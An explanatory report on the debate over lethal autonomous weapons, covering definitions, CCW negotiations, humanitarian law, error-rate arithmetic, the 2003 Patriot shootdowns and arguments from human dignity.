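# Objections to lethal autonomous weapons: unreliability, inherent wrong and strategic cost

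## What autonomous weapons are and how the objections divide

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. Navies have carried such weapons since about 1980, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. The public debate began in the 2000s, when roboticists and philosophers started writing about "killer robots", and in 2013 campaign groups formed a coalition to seek a ban on the weapons. Since 2014 governments have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 the members agreed to keep talking for two more years, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

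These old weapons have become controversial because both their uses and their software are changing. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising, but those limits are loosening. The older systems also run on fixed rules that an engineer can trace after an accident. Newer ones use machine learning, in which programs are trained from examples, and nobody can reliably predict how these programs will behave in conditions unlike the training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that the spread of machine learning to many more kinds of operation is a more urgent problem than autonomy itself.

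### Where the line runs

The think tank CNAS (2021) lists several steps of an attack that the American military has automated: finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot, and homing in at the end. This report calls a weapon autonomous if no person chooses what it hits, so a weapon can automate many of these steps without being autonomous.

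The pilot of a remotely operated drone may sit a continent away, but he watches the video and chooses the target. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or where or when.

Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon on warships, is the best-known example of a weapon that can engage targets by itself. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) explains that it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. The crew decides when to switch it to automatic and can order it to stop, but nobody approves each burst because a missile skimming the sea leaves only seconds to respond.

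The crew of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, can run it so that each launch needs their approval, or in an automatic mode in which it fires unless they intervene. Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target. It detects radar signals and dives on the source. People decide when to launch it, over what area, and which kinds of radar it should search for. They do not choose the particular radar, and may not know at launch whether there is one.

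The small attack drones with autonomous terminal guidance that have become common in Ukraine are harder to classify. A pilot flies the drone by video link, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then holds the lock and steers the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that American policy classes weapons that engage only human-selected targets as semi-autonomous, along with "fire and forget" missiles. On that reading the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the vehicle. It would become one if somebody loaded software that searches for its own target when the link drops. The airframe and the camera could stay the same, which is one reason outsiders find the distinction so hard to police.

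Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. Project Maven, an American programme, runs image recognition over drone video and satellite pictures. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to propose places to strike. Neither applies force, and the ICRC does not count such a system as an autonomous weapon where a human makes the decision. But Sari notes that some of these tools may leave the operator little to do except confirm. Discussing press reports that American forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, Americans for Responsible Innovation says it is unclear whether analysts have the capacity to assess its output. Many of the worries about autonomous weapons therefore also apply to such software.

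### Disputes about the definition

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The ICRC and many states and campaigners use similar definitions. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this definition is far too broad. It covers landmines and missile interceptors and, read literally, also combat dogs and even a chatbot that picks foreign users and posts propaganda at them.

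Narrower definitions also have problems. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that Britain owned no fully autonomous weapons and had no intention of developing any. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must be an artificial agent able to change its own internal states, and perhaps also the rules by which it changes them. Lundgren and Wood reply that no state could lawfully field a weapon that rewrote its own rules in action, because it could not pass the legal review required for new weapons. The definition would therefore settle the legal question before anyone had argued it. Their reply is strong against the condition about rewriting rules, which Taddeo and Blanchard make optional, but weaker against the requirement to change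 internal states, which almost any computer meets. Lundgren and Wood keep the broad definition and add qualifiers for each purpose (against people or objects, in cities or at sea), which is the sensible approach for sorting objections.

*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, describes a long argument among diplomats in September 2025 over whether "identify" belonged beside "select and engage" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The wording matters because it affects which weapons count as autonomous. If an officer tells a weapon to look for tanks of a certain shape and the weapon finds one, either could be said to have selected the target. If the officer's choice of category counts as selecting, hardly any weapon selects alone, and a government could claim to own no autonomous weapons. Sari argues that people and machines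 share the selecting even in a genuinely autonomous system, so a definition should depend on how they divide the work.

In its *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, added "identify" to its definition and stated that a weapon still counts when an operator has set the parameters of the target. The group adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. In a United Nations transcript of the closing session, he distinguishes a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation that the attackers have themselves identified, from a class of targets within which the system finds its own. A weapon that searches within such a class remains inside the definition. He adds that the test is what a system is capable of, whatever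 its designers built it for. Lundgren and Wood still think the definition is too broad. It covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which could include missile defences, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds anyone who uses such a weapon, and most of the legal argument concerns three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they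 must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. For example, a commander who wants to shell a radio mast beside a clinic must satisfy herself that the mast serves the enemy's forces, that the likely harm to patients is not excessive for the military gain, and that using a smaller shell or attacking at a later hour would not achieve the same result with less harm.

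The governments in the CCW group agree at least that these duties fall on states and people, not on machines. Autonomy changes when people can carry them out. The commander can look at the mast before she fires, but an officer who sends out a weapon to hunt for radar trucks can check only a description, because nobody has found a truck yet. According to Sari, the ICRC wants the officer to complete the verification before launch. Sari thinks this is impossible because the duty concerns the actual object attacked, so it cannot be completed until the weapon has found that object.

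### Three grounds of objection

Some critics say that autonomous weapons will strike the wrong targets or behave unpredictably. The strength of this reliability objection depends on how well the weapons perform. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, for instance, doubts that a robot could recognise, as a soldier might, that children have been forced to carry rifles.

The intrinsic objection is that delegating the decision to kill to a machine is wrong or unlawful, however well the machine performs. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a person targeted by a machine becomes an object for destruction, unable to appeal to anyone's humanity. He would have objected even if machines obeyed the law better than soldiers do.

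The strategic objection is that the weapons, even when they work, make war more likely, faster, larger or open to more actors. Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, worries that swarms of them could find and destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could retaliate. This threat, which would grow as the weapons improved, would give both sides a reason to strike first.

These examples come from the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey's 2019 paper *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, which sorts the objections in nearly the same way. In 2018 the ICRC divided them more coarsely, into objections based on the limits of technology and "ethical objections that are independent of technological capability". It conceded that the first kind rest on assumptions that may not hold in future. The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker quotes the ICRC's division in *The Awkwardness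 of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge. He adds that objections of the first kind also depend on the setting, since a machine that nobody should trust in a crowded street might do well enough defending a ship against enemy aircraft.

The ICRC's division separates the reliability objection from the others, but it groups the loss of human dignity with the fear that distance from the battlefield makes violence easier to start. A general who dismisses the dignity objection may still take that fear very seriously. The word "unlawful" also combines different objections. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) gave legality its own category, alongside risk and morality. But a lawyer who calls the weapons unlawful may mean that they will hit civilians, which is an objection about reliability, or may agree with the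 philosopher Peter Asaro that the law presupposes a human judge, an objection that no improvement in the machine can answer.

### Three tests that separate them

Three suppositions help to tell the grounds apart. They are this text's own device, and none of them predicts anything.

Under the **error test**, we assume that the machine errs less than any soldier, both on average and in its rare large failures. The reliability objection then fails, but Heyns's objection still holds and Tamburrini's probably becomes stronger. Amanda Sharkey doubts that a machine could ever be this reliable, because she thinks obeying the law of war requires a real understanding of human beings. If she is right, the reliability objection is permanent, but it is still an objection about performance. The responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held responsible,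 would remain but arise less often, because there would be fewer wrongful deaths.

One way to test an objection, the pilot test, is to suppose that a remote human pilot had caused exactly the same deaths. The intrinsic objection would then no longer apply, because a person made the decision. The test also shows that some complaints only look intrinsic. Ozlem Ulgen, a legal scholar, argues that autonomous weapons offend human dignity partly because their users run no physical risk while their targets do, and because certain missiles burn their victims. Both are equally true when a remote pilot fires. Baker adds that armed forces will probably prefer machines that can switch between remote control and autonomy, so nobody outside the unit could tell which kind of killing had taken place. He grants that a wrong nobody detects is still a wrong, as with a peeping Tom who is never caught, but thinks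 it an awkward basis for regulating war.

In the **single-use test**, one state uses one such weapon once, and no rival can copy it. Most of the strategic objection then no longer applies, because there is no arms race, no spread to militias, and no clash between two sides' algorithms too fast for people to follow. This test separates the objections less cleanly than the other tests do, since one strike on the wrong target in a crisis could start a war. If a malfunction caused that strike, the strategic damage would be a result of unreliability.

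Published objections rarely separate these grounds. In its 2012 report, as summarized by Amanda Sharkey, Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot meet the law's standards, that they lack compassion, that nobody would be accountable, and that leaders who risk no soldiers will go to war more readily. In a later text, Human Rights Watch objects that machines would kill without understanding the value of a life, and warns that biased training data could make them discriminate. Better data might correct the bias, but it would not give machines that understanding. The ICRC (2021) mentions both harm to civilians and the danger of escalation in a single sentence.

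It is reasonable to hold several objections at once, and Amanda Sharkey recommends doing so because she finds human dignity too ambiguous to be the only argument against the weapons. But a reply to one objection may not answer the others. Russia's delegate told the CCW committee in September 2026 that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and added that the weapons could significantly reduce harm. If that is true, it answers the reliability objection but not the intrinsic and strategic ones.

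### Feasibility and necessity

Two questions that apply to any weapon help distinguish the three objections. The first is feasibility, or whether engineers can build the weapon to do what its users ask of it. The second is necessity, which here means whether a state needs the weapon and would be safer with it, assuming it works. (This is different from "military necessity", a principle of the law of war.) The reliability objection is about feasibility, and the strategic objection is largely about necessity. The intrinsic objection is about neither, since a person can accept that a weapon works and that the state needs it, and still hold that the state must do without it.

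Americans for Responsible Innovation title one part of their paper "The Technology is Not There Yet". This is a claim about feasibility, and the word "yet" implies that it may stop being true. In the same paper, the group presents what it considers the strongest operational argument for autonomy, which is that when an enemy jams the radio link, an autonomous drone continues its mission while a remotely piloted one stops working. This shows that the autonomous drone is useful in a fight. But a government deciding whether it needs the drone must also ask what its rivals will do with their own drones, which it cannot learn from testing.

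## The objection that the weapons are unreliable

A weapon that chooses its own targets has to tell a tank from a tractor and a soldier from a farmer well enough for its users to obey the rule of distinction. Critics who raise the reliability objection doubt that any machine can do this in a real war.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes a soldier who must tell a fearful civilian from a threatening enemy. The two may look and move alike, so the soldier has to understand the person's intentions, which Human Rights Watch thinks a robot could not do. Roboticists had proposed remedies, including "strong AI" that would try to imitate human thought, but Human Rights Watch replied that machines with these additions would still lack the human qualities that the law demands. This claim is stronger than an objection about reliability needs, because if a machine did distinguish civilians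 from enemies correctly, how it did so would make no difference to the civilians' safety.

Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, gives more technical reasons why machines would make mistakes. He wrote that cameras, infrared sensors and lasers might establish that something is a human being, but not much else, and that British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Programmers also lacked a usable definition of a civilian. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Even with good sensors, a robot would lack what Sharkey calls battlefield awareness. The Harpy can check whether a radar signal is friendly, but not whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

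Parts of this objection are out of date. Sharkey thought that machines might gain some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Fourteen years later, small drones in Ukraine use cameras to stay locked on a vehicle. Machine learning has also weakened the point about definitions, since programmers can now supply pictures of tanks instead of writing down what a tank looks like. The point about common sense has held up better, because a picture of a radar on a roof doesn't show why somebody put it there.

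Sharkey sees a similar gap in proportionality. Software can already help with what he calls the easy problem, choosing the munition that does the least damage. The US military used a program called "bugsplat" for this. If 200 children were in a school near the target, he says, such a program might find a bomb that would kill only 50 of them. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Someone has to weigh the children's deaths against the military advantage, which depends on how the war is going and whether the strike will turn the local population against the attackers.

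The ICRC is concerned more with whether users can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do than with what the machine can recognise. The user relies on a target profile, a general description such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle, and the weapon strikes whatever matches it. For the strike to be lawful, the profile must describe only military objectives, the sensor must detect the right features, the software must respond to them correctly, and the munition must hit the target the software selected. If each of these four steps independently worked 99% of the time, the whole process would work about 96% of the time. If nobody can understand, predict or explain the output of this process, the ICRC argues, using the weapon is tantamount to "blind firing", which the law forbids.

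### How the weapons fail

Engineers train a modern target-recognition program by giving it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match the ones supplied. The program relies on whatever statistical patterns separated the pictures, which may have little to do with what a person would look for. If most of the tanks in the pictures stood on sand, the program may treat sand as evidence of a tank. Given a picture taken on snow, it still produces a label, often with high confidence, unless its designers gave it a way to flag unfamiliar scenes.

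Speakers at a workshop held by the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) called such systems "brittle", meaning that they can fail suddenly and in ways nobody predicted. Project Maven's developers ran into this problem early. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman recounts in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that they trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, then found that the trial area differed enough to require further rounds of work.

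An enemy has good reason to look for these gaps. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and other deceptive countermeasures among the dangers. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radio and radar emissions, may be easy to deceive. According to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article that defends some uses of autonomy, these missiles generally lock onto the strongest source in their field of view and cannot tell a civilian source from a military one. An enemy who knows this can switch off his own radar and put a powerful transmitter beside a clinic, so that the missile kills patients while working as designed.

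Unlike bad weather, deception is deliberate. An enemy who finds a trick that works will use it again, so an error rate measured on a test range, where nobody was trying to cause errors, may be a poor predictor of the rate in battle. This is one reason the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

Two systems can also go wrong together when each works properly alone. Suppose that one side's drone swerves sharply whenever a radar locks onto it, and that the other side's air defence treats a sharp swerve towards its position as an attack. Each rule is sensible, but together they can trigger a missile launch that neither programmer intended. Engineers can test their drone against their own air defences, but rarely against the enemy's. The same problem arises within one side's swarm, because the drones' responses to one another may produce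 behaviour that nobody programmed. The ICRC doubts that a commander who could describe this behaviour only with probabilities could direct the weapon or limit its effects as the law requires.

Shared software adds the danger that many weapons will make the same mistake at once. If 1,000 soldiers each drive past an ambulance every day, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of mistaking it for an army truck, on average one of them makes the mistake each day. The chance that ten or more make it on the same day is about one in ten million. If 1,000 drones replace the soldiers, and their shared program fails only in a certain winter light that occurs one day in 1,000, the average is still one mistake a day. But the drones might make no mistakes for nearly three years and then attack 1,000 ambulances in an afternoon. As Sharkey puts it, "When a machine goes wrong it can go really wrong".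 Shared software also lets engineers correct every copy at once, provided they find the flaw and someone pays for the correction.

### What an error rate means in a crowd

An accuracy figure such as 99% can mislead, because the harm also depends on how many civilians the weapon scans. Suppose a crowd of 10,000 people contains 100 fighters, and a classifier is right 99% of the time about both fighters and civilians. It flags 99 of the 100 fighters and 1% of the 9,900 civilians, which is also 99 people, so half of the people it flags are civilians.

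With the same classifier and a different crowd, the result changes completely:

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

To bring the civilian share down to 1% in the crowd with 100 fighters, developers would have to cut the error rate on civilians from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. Checking each flagged person a second time would achieve nearly as much, but only if the second check's errors were independent of the first's. It would clear all but one of the 99 flagged civilians and still flag 98 of the fighters. However, the same program checking the same man in the same light will probably repeat its mistake, and an operator who has learned to trust the program may make that mistake too.

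Rare targets also make training harder. In 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive who then chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, said that machine learning was much harder to apply to terrorism than to road traffic, because terrorism is too rare to provide many examples. Suchman quotes him in her discussion of Maven.

This arithmetic shows that nobody can judge a classifier for use against people without knowing where its owner will deploy it. The arithmetic applies equally to human observers, since one with the same error rates would flag the same 99 civilians.

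### How many tests would be enough

An error rate of one in 10,000 is also very hard to demonstrate. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make the result even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

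If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

The trials must also be varied and resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Thirty thousand runs in a desert are weak evidence of how it will perform in a city in the rain, and replaying one recorded scene 30,000 times amounts to a single trial. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever engineers change the software. The ICRC is especially worried about weapons whose machine learning continues after an attack begins, because the weapon in the field may no longer be the one that passed the test. Simulators can run millions of trials, but only of situations that their programmers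 thought to include. The computer scientist David Parnas raised this difficulty about missile defence software in 1985.

### Whether a machine could learn what a combatant is

Both calculations assume that each person in the crowd is either a fighter or a civilian, and that somebody knows which. Suchman disputes this, and better software would not resolve her objection. In *AI and National Security*, an interview with Justin Hendrix (2021), she compares telling fighters from civilians with sorting pictures of cats and dogs, a classic example in machine learning. Cats and dogs are stable categories, so people can label huge numbers of pictures without having to say exactly how they tell the animals apart. They cannot label people as "combatant" or "terrorist" in the same way, because it is often deeply uncertain who belongs in the category.

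The law adds to the difficulty by making a person's status depend on conduct. Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. A person can therefore change from a lawful target to a protected person within an hour without changing clothes.

This becomes a problem as soon as someone labels the training pictures. For Maven, people hand-labelled 150,000 images using 38 categories. Suchman asks what those categories were, and what makes a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck". The labels record only what the labellers believed. If they tended to see any group of young men around a truck as a threat, the software would learn to do the same, and it would score as accurate when tested against more of their labels. A developer could honestly report 99% accuracy without anyone knowing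 how many of the people flagged were fighters.

Suchman therefore distinguishes how precisely a weapon hits its designated target from how precisely anyone decides who should be a target, and argues that improving the first does not improve the second. Her evidence is the American drone campaign in Pakistan, where the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 3,341 deaths between 2004 and 2015. It could identify only 52 of the dead, or 1.6%, as high-value targets. It identified 534 as civilians and another 190 as children, and categorized the remaining 2,565, more than three-quarters, as "other".

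"Other" does not mean innocent, and human operators carried out all of these strikes. A defender of autonomy could therefore use the figures to argue that machines would have a low standard to beat. Suchman answers that automation would entrench the method behind such strikes. American intelligence officials proposed to recognise enemies by their patterns of movement where friend and enemy look alike, and software can measure movement in video. In her view, a program that did this faster would produce more targets without better grounds for choosing them.

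Her argument is strongest for counter-terrorism and insurgency, where fighters wear no uniform. It is much weaker for a weapon that targets warships, because a warship is a military objective by its nature and will normally still be one when the missile arrives. The ICRC makes a similar distinction. It considers it difficult, if not impossible, to write a target profile for people, or for objects such as houses that become military objectives only when someone uses them for fighting.

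The category of combatant cannot be completely unstable, or soldiers could not obey the law either. But soldiers who are in doubt can wait, shout a warning or ask someone who knows the village, whereas a weapon that matches sensor readings to a profile will strike when the profile fits.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system showed several of these failures in Iraq. On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and within weeks another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, with three aircrew killed in total. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

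Patriot relied partly on identification friend or foe. A ground station sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with a code. If the transponder is broken or switched off, no code comes back and the aircraft may look hostile. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder for the loss of the Tornado. In a statement carried by Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, it said the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* doubted that Central Command's explanation could account for three separate incidents.

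A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot system as a whole. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software". That design would suit a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to check the software's decisions. The task force also found that the identification system "performed very poorly", and that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could have told them to hold their fire. *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, published by Arms Control Wonk, quotes the task force's remark that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise". The task force was puzzled that nobody had ever had the resolve to fix it properly.

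The crowd calculation helps to explain why Patriot shot down friendly aircraft. As the physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times, the Iraqi air force was grounded, so there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. Every aircraft that a Patriot system classed as hostile was therefore a false alarm, however good the system was on average. The task force still called Patriot a "substantial success" because it appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but about two of its eleven kills were friendly aircraft.

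A human crew fired at the Tornado, so the battery was not strictly acting as an autonomous weapon. According to SpaceNews, the task force still concluded that Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets. Both can be true, because a crew that has learned to trust the software adds little protection when the software is wrong. CNAS (2017) called the causes "a complex mix of human and machine failures". Critics can fairly use the case to show that putting a person at the controls does not cure unreliability. It is weaker evidence that machines do worse than people, because nobody knows how many aircraft a less automated battery would have shot down, or how many missiles it would have let through.

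### The evidence on newer systems

There is far less public evidence about newer weapons that use machine learning. Armed forces seldom publish error rates, partly because an enemy could use the information. Suchman notes that the Department of Defense claimed all 5,000 documents about Google's work on Maven were exempt from release under freedom of information law.

Long experience with older autonomous weapons is little help in estimating how often newer ones would make mistakes, because armed forces have mostly used the older ones under supervision and away from civilians. For example, thirty years of using a ship's gun against missiles over open sea provides little evidence of how often a drone would mistake a farmer for a fighter in a village. Armed forces are now loosening those limits and moving towards the uses with which they have the least experience.

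Even *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, which opposes a ban, suspects that many designs, especially those built with machine learning, will fail proper legal and technical tests, and accepts that for a time perhaps none will pass. That suspicion and the ICRC's doubts about targeting people are both judgements. Without published trials on realistic targets, in bad weather and against an enemy trying to deceive the weapons, outsiders cannot say how large the errors are.

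### What standard the weapons should meet

Defenders reply that reliability depends on how a weapon is used, though critics talk about it as if it were a fixed property of the weapon. *Reliability Standards* gives the example of a rifle. How often it jams depends on whether the soldier is in a forest, a swamp or a sandy desert, and on whether he keeps the sand out of the breech, so no single number describes its reliability. Likewise, the useful question about an autonomous weapon is whether a particular user can rely on it for a particular task. If an anti-radiation missile strikes a civilian transmitter, the article blames the people who used it where there were civilian transmitters, because the missile did what anyone who understood it would have expected.

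The table above supports part of this, since the same classifier produced 1% civilians in one crowd and 91% in another. But blaming the user does not make anyone safer. If a weapon is safe only in certain places, civilians depend on commanders to keep it there, even when the commanders are losing and the enemy has moved into a town. The ICRC has found that armed forces are already relaxing the limits on where they use these weapons, which is a reason to doubt that commanders will keep to them.

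The article also denies that a weapon must be unreliable because nobody can see how its software works. Nobody can see inside the head of an assault dog or a soldier either, yet both can be highly reliable. This is a fair answer to the claim that opacity alone makes a weapon unreliable, but it is a weaker reason to trust a new weapon, because armies have long experience of how dogs and soldiers fail. Weapons that run the same software could also all fail at once, which dogs do not.

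Another dispute is what to compare the machines with. Soldiers get tired and frightened and sometimes want revenge, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin believes that machines could behave better. Demanding perfection only of machines would be a double standard. *Reliability Standards* proposes comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use traditional ones, since technicians and commanders will still have to maintain, arm and direct the machines. This is better than comparing soldiers with machines, but it has to include how often each group attacks. If an autonomous weapon makes half as many mistakes per attack but its owners attack ten times as often, they will make five times as many mistakes.

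Armies may lawfully use imperfect weapons, such as shells that scatter and bombs that sometimes miss. The law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as required. *Reliability Standards* points out that gunners who shell a trench make no new judgement between shells, so an autonomous system that clears the same trench within a short time and a small area arguably needs no further judgement either. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the system may encounter wounded and surrendering men whom the gunners would never have seen.

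Critics can also distinguish a recognition error from a miss. A gunner knows roughly how far his shells scatter around the point he chose, so he can consider what else lies within that distance. A recognition program may pick the wrong object anywhere in its search area, and its user may have no measured error rate to weigh against the military advantage. Users can therefore make the advance check that the ICRC wants only if they limit the area, the time and the types of target.

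*Burden of Proof* argues that the objection supports testing, not a ban. It accepts that anyone who wants to field a particular weapon must show that it can comply with the law, in rigorous tests that reproduce the conditions of use. But it rejects the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply, which a single counterexample is enough to refute. Its counterexample is uncrewed fighters that attack only aircraft inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. By definition, everyone flying there is a combatant, and the crew of a modern fighter can surrender only by bailing out.

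The counterexample is logically sound, but the Patriot accidents make it less reassuring in practice, because the aircraft those batteries shot down were also military, and they were friendly. Killing an ally by mistake may not break the rule of distinction, but no air force would call a weapon that did so reliable. An airliner could also stray into the zone. The counterexample does not refute the ICRC's position either, since the ICRC wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that target human beings or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and to restrict the rest.

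Another problem is that states review their own weapons. *Burden of Proof* itself warns that arms makers and interested militaries may press for lower requirements if too many designs fail. The ICRC (2019) observed that industry standards for autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars already impose stringent requirements for predictability, reliability and human supervision, and it would be strange to require less of autonomous weapons.

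A strict enough testing requirement would have nearly the same effect as a ban on some weapons. Suppose a government required proof that a drone hunting fighters in a city would wrongly attack a civilian in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. The drone would have to complete about 30,000 trials without an error, and repeat them after every significant change to its software. The trials would have to include people who run away, surrender or carry tools that look like rifles, while an opposing team tried to fool the sensors. No such drone is likely to pass soon, though a later design could. The government could set a looser requirement for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, because its mistakes would endanger few civilians.

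## The objection that delegating killing is wrong or unlawful in itself

Peter Asaro would object to an autonomous weapon even if it passed such tests and attacked the wrong people less often than any soldier does. He wrote in 2012 that people have a duty to review any automated process before it starts to use lethal force, even one "measurably better than human performance". In *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, Lim (2019) considers a weapon this reliable the interesting case, because nobody proposes to use weapons that cannot obey the law, and people who predict that technology will fall short are usually wrong.

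Critics who agree with Asaro argue that a machine cannot respect the person it kills, that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does, that it cannot kill for the right reasons, or that the law requires a person's judgement. These arguments are meant to hold however well the machine performs, but parts of them depend on its performance.

### Dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns asked the UN Human Rights Council for a moratorium on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes his argument that machines should not have power over life and death because they "lack morality and mortality". A machine cannot die or grieve, so it cannot understand what it takes from a person by killing them. Heyns later wrote that a human being should "decide afresh" each time whether to use force against another. He thought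 that people who leave this decision to machines also damage their own dignity, because they give up the chance to make a moral choice.

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn (2013) traced the problem to emotion. In their view values come from sacrifices, and a robot follows orders without any notion of sacrifice. It feels no rage when the enemy kills its comrades, but it also fails to realise how terrible it is to kill the wrong person. Lim turns these remarks into an argument with explicit premises, which runs roughly as follows:

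1. An autonomous weapon has no emotions.
2. A killer without emotions cannot respect the person it kills.
3. Killing someone without respect is wrong.
4. Therefore killing someone with an autonomous weapon is wrong.

Lim includes emotion because critics otherwise merely assert that killing by machine is disrespectful, which is the point in dispute. He then rejects the argument. If respect requires the killer to feel the gravity of each death, much ordinary combat is also disrespectful, since a soldier fighting for his life sees the enemy mainly as an obstacle to his survival. Emotions also cause mistakes. Lim cites an American helicopter gunner in Iraq who mistook a journalist's camera for a gun in 2007. He adds that nobody has shown that machines could never have emotions. If they could, premise 1 would depend on the state of technology, but on what machines can feel rather than how accurately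 they shoot.

Other replies compare autonomous weapons with weapons armies already use. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, describes an artilleryman who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions without knowing whom it will kill. Nobody may learn why it killed one soldier and spared the man beside him. An autonomous weapon sent to attack enemy soldiers also picks its victims more or less arbitrarily, from a category that a person chose. A critic could answer that the artilleryman at least knows what it is to risk his life, but NATO's pilots over Kosovo bombed given coordinates from 15,000 feet and went home without seeing anyone they killed. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten human dignity, which would be an argument for pacifism, or none of them does.

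Mines are a less useful comparison than artillery for defenders of autonomous weapons. A mine cannot recognise the people it kills, but most states have banned anti-personnel mines, so a critic can consistently condemn both weapons. Critics would find it harder to condemn artillery, because few of them want to ban it.

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, asked a similar question of two theories of dignity in a 2018 post on an ICRC blog. Kant grounded dignity in autonomy, meaning our capacity to govern our actions by universal moral principles. Pop agrees that a weapon that kills people destroys their power to choose, but a cruise missile does that too. On the other theory, developed by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, dignity is a high rank that all human beings share, so it might be an insult to be killed by something of lower rank. Pop objects that a virus also ranks lower,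 and we don't think influenza insults the people it kills. The virus is a weaker example than the missile because nobody sends it. An officer chose to send the machine, and the insult could lie in that choice.

Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) makes roughly this objection. According to a published reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), he holds that accepted weapons can transmit respect for enemy combatants, while autonomous weapons transmit no respect or even transmit disrespect. The reply calls this distinction illusory, and it is hard to see how an accepted weapon such as a 500-pound bomb transmits respect.

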